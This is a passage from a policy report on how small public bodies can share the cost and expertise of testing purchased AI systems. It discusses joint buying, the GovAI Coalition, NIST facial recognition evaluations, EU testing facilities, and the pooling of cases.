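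| Monitoring | Keep and supply logs | Combine customers' results, report faults | Sample decisions, record complaints |
| Correcting or stopping | Repair the model | Show that the repair worked | Suspend use, compensate people |

A US town would have to put most of the vendor's tasks into its contract, because no general federal law imposes them.

Even if vendors did everything in the second and third columns, the municipality would still pay for checking flagged claims and monitoring decisions, its largest costs.

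The third column is hardest for a small body because many of the tasks in it need a statistician to check them. Reading a test report and rerunning part of the analysis takes less time than doing the whole test, but a town with no statistician can't do either. Much of this checking is about the product rather than the town, so one competent checker could do it for every customer.

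## Sharing the work through joint buying and public testing bodies

Small public bodies that can't each employ that checker could share one. So far they have mostly shared forms and contracts, which are easier to pass around. A *shared testing body*, a publicly funded organisation that tests AI systems once for many buyers, is harder to set up. The best-established example tests facial recognition, not the fraud models and drafting tools that towns and courts buy.

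### The GovAI Coalition

San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with about 50 government agencies. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). *A California Strategy to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Public Service Delivery* (Brymner, 2026) gives over 750 agencies for the same month, so the count may depend on who qualifies as a member.

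The coalition has grown on very little money. The Packard Foundation's *City of San Jose* page lists a 12-month grant of $150,000 in 2025, which is about $167 for each of 900 agencies, not counting any staff time members contributed. Government Technology reported that, according to San José's chief information officer, being a city initiative limited the coalition's ability to grow and raise funds. In April 2026 the city council approved turning the coalition into an independent non-profit. ArcaMax reported that getting federal non-profit status would take about nine months, so the change may not be complete until early 2027. The coalition is still active, with a summit planned for 9 to 11 December 2026.

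The coalition has little power over vendors beyond refusing membership to those that don't submit an AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues note that agencies often fall back on security certificates because nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular use. Hundreds of agencies may therefore each try to interpret the same vague FactSheets. The coalition could reduce this duplication at little expense by letting members post vendors' answers to their follow-up questions.

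### Buying as a group

The GovAI Coalition says its members had submitted more than 100 contracts for cooperative purchasing by August 2025. Joining a finished contract saves work, but it spreads any weak terms and gives the vendor no reason to improve them. Buyers have more influence if they agree on their demands before any of them signs.

Suppose a fraud-detection vendor would have to spend €200,000 to give customers usable logs and a test account. It expects to earn €50,000 in profit from each municipality over a five-year contract. If one municipality insists on access, the vendor is better off losing the sale, but if five insist together, refusing would cost it €250,000, so it should agree.

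This works only if the group is willing to turn the vendor down. The vendor could offer one member a discount to make a separate deal, so the members should commit in writing beforehand to negotiating together. They should also try to approve two vendors that use the same data format. If all five choose the same product and can't easily switch, they will have little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

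### Borrowing experts

The municipality's budget for its fraud model included 48 hours of a statistician's time in the first year and 10 in each later year. A full-time statistician working 1,500 hours a year could therefore support about 30 municipalities that are buying such a model, or 150 that already have one. A county or an association of towns could employ that person even if none of its members could do so alone.

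Universities sometimes do this work. Researchers from Georgetown and Cornell evaluated a chatbot that helps Los Angeles County caseworkers find information about benefit programmes. Brymner reports that, in a randomised trial, caseworkers with the chatbot answered clients 30% more accurately than those without it. But Los Angeles County is huge, and a town of 5,000 people may struggle to interest a research team.

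State bodies and parent organisations can test tools for smaller bodies. California's Judicial Council validated four pretrial risk tools across a range of counties, giving small courts studies they could not have produced alone. US hospitals that belong to a larger system were far more likely than independent ones to have tested their predictive models. Larger systems also have more money, so having a shared team probably explains only part of the gap.

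Specialist units in some national governments found it hard to get agencies to consult them, so a county team should automatically receive the intake form for every high-risk purchase. It would also need the authority to refuse a purchase, or direct access to someone who has that authority.

Brymner proposes that California pay its technology department to run a "sandbox" where local agencies could try vendors' tools on synthetic data (invented records that resemble real ones) without exposing residents' files. But vendors would volunteer their products, so the weakest might never be tested, and the synthetic data may lack the unusual cases that cause trouble in real records.

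### How NIST tests facial recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, runs the most developed shared tests. Developers submit their face recognition algorithms, and NIST tests them on large collections of photographs and publishes the results. In *one-to-one* tests, the algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In *one-to-many* tests, it searches a database for a face, as the police might.

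The trade news site Biometric Update reported on an Iris ID algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 in one of the one-to-one tests. NIST set the threshold so that the algorithm would wrongly match different people only once in a million comparisons. At that threshold, it failed to recognise 1.08% of the pairs of the same person. A buyer can compare these figures directly with those of rival products, but the FactSheets don't allow such a comparison.

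The buyer still has to work out what the result means for its own use. Suppose a police force used the same threshold to search a database of 500,000 photos for someone who isn't in it. With one false match per million comparisons, the chance of at least one false match would be roughly 40%. An algorithm that works well at a passport gate could therefore regularly point the police to innocent people, which is a good reason to test searches separately.

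NIST's tests have been good at exposing problems. For a 2019 report, it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. Most of the algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. The disparities remained almost seven years later (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). NIST measures products but doesn't decide which ones governments may buy. A buying group could put pressure on developers by refusing any product whose results exceed an agreed limit.

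Vendors have a commercial reason to take part, because they use good results in their marketing. Testing may also have helped facial recognition improve. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested several identity technologies, facial recognition did best. HSToday suggested that decades of independent government testing might be one reason, although the other technologies may have had harder tasks.

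In October 2026, NIST introduced a minimum standard for new entrants to its one-to-many face recognition test. They must first reach a set accuracy in one-to-one comparisons, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). A shared testing body with a limited budget could likewise use a cheap test to screen out weak products before running an expensive one.

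Facial recognition is unusually well suited to shared testing because whether two photos show the same person doesn't vary by town. Whether a benefit claim is judged fraudulent depends on local rules and on how thoroughly the claim was investigated. A body that tested fraud models would first have to collect properly investigated claims from several municipalities, which could easily cost more than running the test.

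### The EU's testing facilities

The EU has spent much more on AI testing, but mainly to help developers. It has four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for agriculture, health, manufacturing, and smart cities and communities. The European Commission says the EU and member states fund them with more than €220 million in total, and describes them as open to "all technology providers". Developers get technical support and can test nearly finished products in realistic conditions, but the facilities cannot keep a bad product off the market.

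A 2023 launch announcement published by FIWARE compared the EU's testing facilities to Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings so that people can choose a safer one. The facilities' main customers, however, are the companies that make the products.

TEF-Health, the facility most relevant to hospitals, has €60 million and 51 partners, including leading hospitals and certification authorities, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*. TEF-Health says its Portuguese partners score applications from small companies and accept those that average at least 5 out of 7. A hospital could benefit if its vendor used the service and shared the results. The project is due to end on 31 December 2027, seven months before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices. Unless the EU extends the project, hospitals may lose the service when more vendors need it.

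CitCom.ai, the facility for cities, comes closer to serving buyers. LIST's *CitCom.ai* says that municipalities can use the facility to test AI before adopting it, and lists vendor lock-in among the concerns the facility addresses. But RISE, a Swedish research institute, expects the facility to give practical support mainly to municipalities' suppliers. It covers areas such as energy, transport and urban services, so a town with a new traffic system is more likely to find help there than one with a benefits model.

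It is hard to tell how much testing the facilities have done. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) lists the four testing facilities among the programme's achievements but does not give the number of products they have tested. It reports that the EU's separate network of digital innovation hubs delivered more than 29,000 services, about a quarter of them related to testing technology. The *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) recommends incentives for small companies and public organisations to use the infrastructure, and suggests vouchers for using it across borders. If a town could spend a voucher on testing a product it was considering, the town would be the testing facility's customer.

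The AI Act provides for another kind of testing body. The European Commission's *Article 84* page says the Commission must designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". These bodies are meant to give authorities technical advice and test products at their request. To prepare, the EU offered €1.5 million for a two-year pilot, described in EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. Applications closed in May 2024, and the Commission does not appear to have designated a permanent structure yet.

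According to the pilot's description, the structures should serve only market surveillance authorities, the Commission and other government bodies. Not serving vendors would protect the testers' independence. But a municipality probably couldn't order a test directly and would have to persuade its national authority to ask for one. The pilot's budget is also far smaller than the €220 million for the facilities that help developers, although a permanent structure would presumably get more.

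### One test for 300 buyers

Suppose it costs $150,000 to test a fraud model thoroughly, which includes collecting cases from several places, comparing error rates between groups and writing a report that a clerk can use. If 300 buyers each paid for the same test, they would spend $45 million in total, whereas splitting the price of one test run by a shared body would cost each buyer $500.

Each buyer would still have to check its own data, train its staff and review flagged claims. The municipality in the earlier budget spent about €18,000 on such local work in the first year. With $18,000 per buyer, the totals are:

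| | Each buyer tests alone | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Product test | $45,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Local work | $5,400,000 | $5,400,000 |
| Total | $50,400,000 | $5,550,000 |
| Cost per buyer | $168,000 | $18,500 |

Sharing cuts the cost of the product test by more than 99%, but the total cost by only 89%. Local work makes up almost all of the remaining cost.

The $45 million is also unrealistic, because few small buyers would pay for such a test on their own. The Federation of American Scientists reports a median state AI contract of about $1 million, so the test would add 15% to its cost. For a town that pays $50,000 a year for its model, the test would cost as much as three years of use. Most towns would skip it, so their choice is between paying $500 toward a shared test and having no thorough test.

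Sharing saves each buyer the most when a product has many customers. With only five, the same $150,000 test would cost each of them $30,000. If the vendor releases two updates a year and each retest costs $30,000, testing the product costs $210,000 in its first year. A testing body with $3 million a year could take on 14 new products. It should choose them by how many people they affect and how badly an error could hurt someone, not by which vendors ask first.

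### Pooling cases

More money won't give a small town more fraud cases to test an AI system on, but the town can combine its cases with those of other towns. The rural hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year would need four years to collect enough for a reasonably precise test, while ten such hospitals together would need five months.

That is slightly optimistic, because patients in one hospital share its doctors, laboratory and routines, so an extra patient from the same hospital adds less information than one from a new hospital. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per hospital and *ρ* measures how similar cases in the same hospital are. If *ρ* is 0.02, a year's 600 cases from ten hospitals provide as much information as about 275 independent cases. The same number from 30 hospitals, with 20 cases each, would provide as much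 as about 435. Small hospitals are therefore especially valuable to a pool, even though each contributes few cases.

Pooling also makes it practical to compare groups of patients. If one group makes up a tenth of patients, it takes about 1,600 sepsis cases overall to tell whether the alert misses 30% of that group's cases rather than 20%. One rural hospital would need 27 years to collect that many, while thirty hospitals would need about 11 months, or somewhat longer after the correction.

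A pooled average can hide a failure at one hospital. If an alert catches 80% of cases in nine of the ten hospitals and 30% in the tenth, the pooled figure is still 75%. The tenth hospital would have caught only 18 of its 60 cases, instead of the expected 48 or so. The testing body should therefore send each hospital its own results alongside the average. Once the pooled estimate is precise, the local check only has to detect large departures from it, and 20 cases can be enough for that.

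All the participants have to count the same thing. If one town counts repayment orders as fraud and another counts convictions, their combined total is meaningless. They also have to protect people's privacy. The EU's new permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias doesn't allow others to access the data, so each town would probably have to count its own cases and send only totals. Even a total can identify a family if a small town has only one case in a group, so the testing body should publish combined figures.

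### Keeping shared tests relevant

The most obvious objection to shared testing is that a product can behave differently in each place. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that NIST's rankings of software that estimates people's ages from photos change with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold. A testing body can partly address this by testing at several sites and publishing results for each set of conditions. A town could then look up the results for places with similar benefit rules and residents before doing its own check.

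Published error counts are more useful than a certificate because a town can apply its own limit to them. Both vendors and outside certifiers may accept more errors than the town would. Certificates are still useful for requirements that every buyer shares, such as the ability to export the product's logs.

Test results also go out of date when the vendor updates the product. If updates come twice a year and each retest takes three months, customers who install updates immediately will be using an untested version half the time. Approval should therefore apply only to a specific version, and contracts should let customers keep that version until the new results are out. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. For a court drafting tool whose underlying language model changes often, the testing body would need a test it could run within days.

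Vendors may also tune their products to the test. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 250 cases, and each version really catches 80% of cases. If the versions' results vary independently, the best will score about 85% by luck alone. With three versions, the best will score about 82%. NIST says developers can submit to its main face tests only once every four months, or three times a year. This limits how much they can gain by trying repeatedly.

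NIST also suspended its tests in August 2025 to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets, Biometric Update (2025) reported. New data make it harder for vendors to score well by tuning their products to the old test. They also help when a test has become too easy to separate good products from very good ones. ROC (2024), a facial recognition company, said this had happened with some of NIST's tests, and that newer uses, such as checking identity on a phone, lacked regular tests. A testing body should therefore keep its test cases secret, replace them regularly and ask buyers which uses its tests don't cover.

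Vendors could also influence the testers, so buyers or governments should pay for the tests. Staff who help a vendor improve a product should not also judge it. The EU should keep this in mind if it asks its existing facilities, which advise developers, to do tests for public buyers.

### When the shared tester is wrong or closed

If 300 towns rely on one test, one mistake affects all of them. Suppose each town choosing alone has a 20% chance of buying a bad fraud-detection model, and a shared testing body has a 5% chance of wrongly approving one that all 300 then buy. Sharing reduces the average number of towns with a bad model from 60 to 15, but it creates a 5% chance that every town has the same bad model.

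The testing body can reduce this danger by approving a new product for ten towns first and expanding only after seeing their results. It should also try to approve at least two products for each use, so that towns have an alternative. Sharing also helps when one town finds a fault, because the testing body can warn the other 299 the same day. If towns had bought different products without telling anyone, each might have to discover its own product's faults.

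A shared testing body can also close if it loses its funding. A lapse in US government funding suspended NIST's face tests again weeks after the 2025 upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. During the shutdown, NIST processed no submissions and answered no enquiries. The US immigration service kept handling applications because it relies mainly on fees. If 2,000 small public bodies each paid $1,500 a year, they could fund a testing body with a $3 million budget that didn't depend on a yearly vote. Poor towns might need a discount, and the body would still need a reserve for years when members leave.

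The hardest problem may be that buyers stop checking a product themselves once someone else has approved it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI, but the incentive is clear, since a busy clerk can file the test report and move on. Test reports should therefore start with what the testers did not check, such as whether caseworkers have time to review the cases the system flags.

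Approval could also be conditional. A town could use the product for six months, but to keep using it after that, the town would have to add its counts of flagged claims, confirmed fraud and successful appeals to the pool. If 300 towns each supplied 20 confirmed cases, the pool would contain 6,000, although a very small town might need two years to find its 20. The testing body could not enforce this condition by itself, but a buying group could write it into the shared contract.
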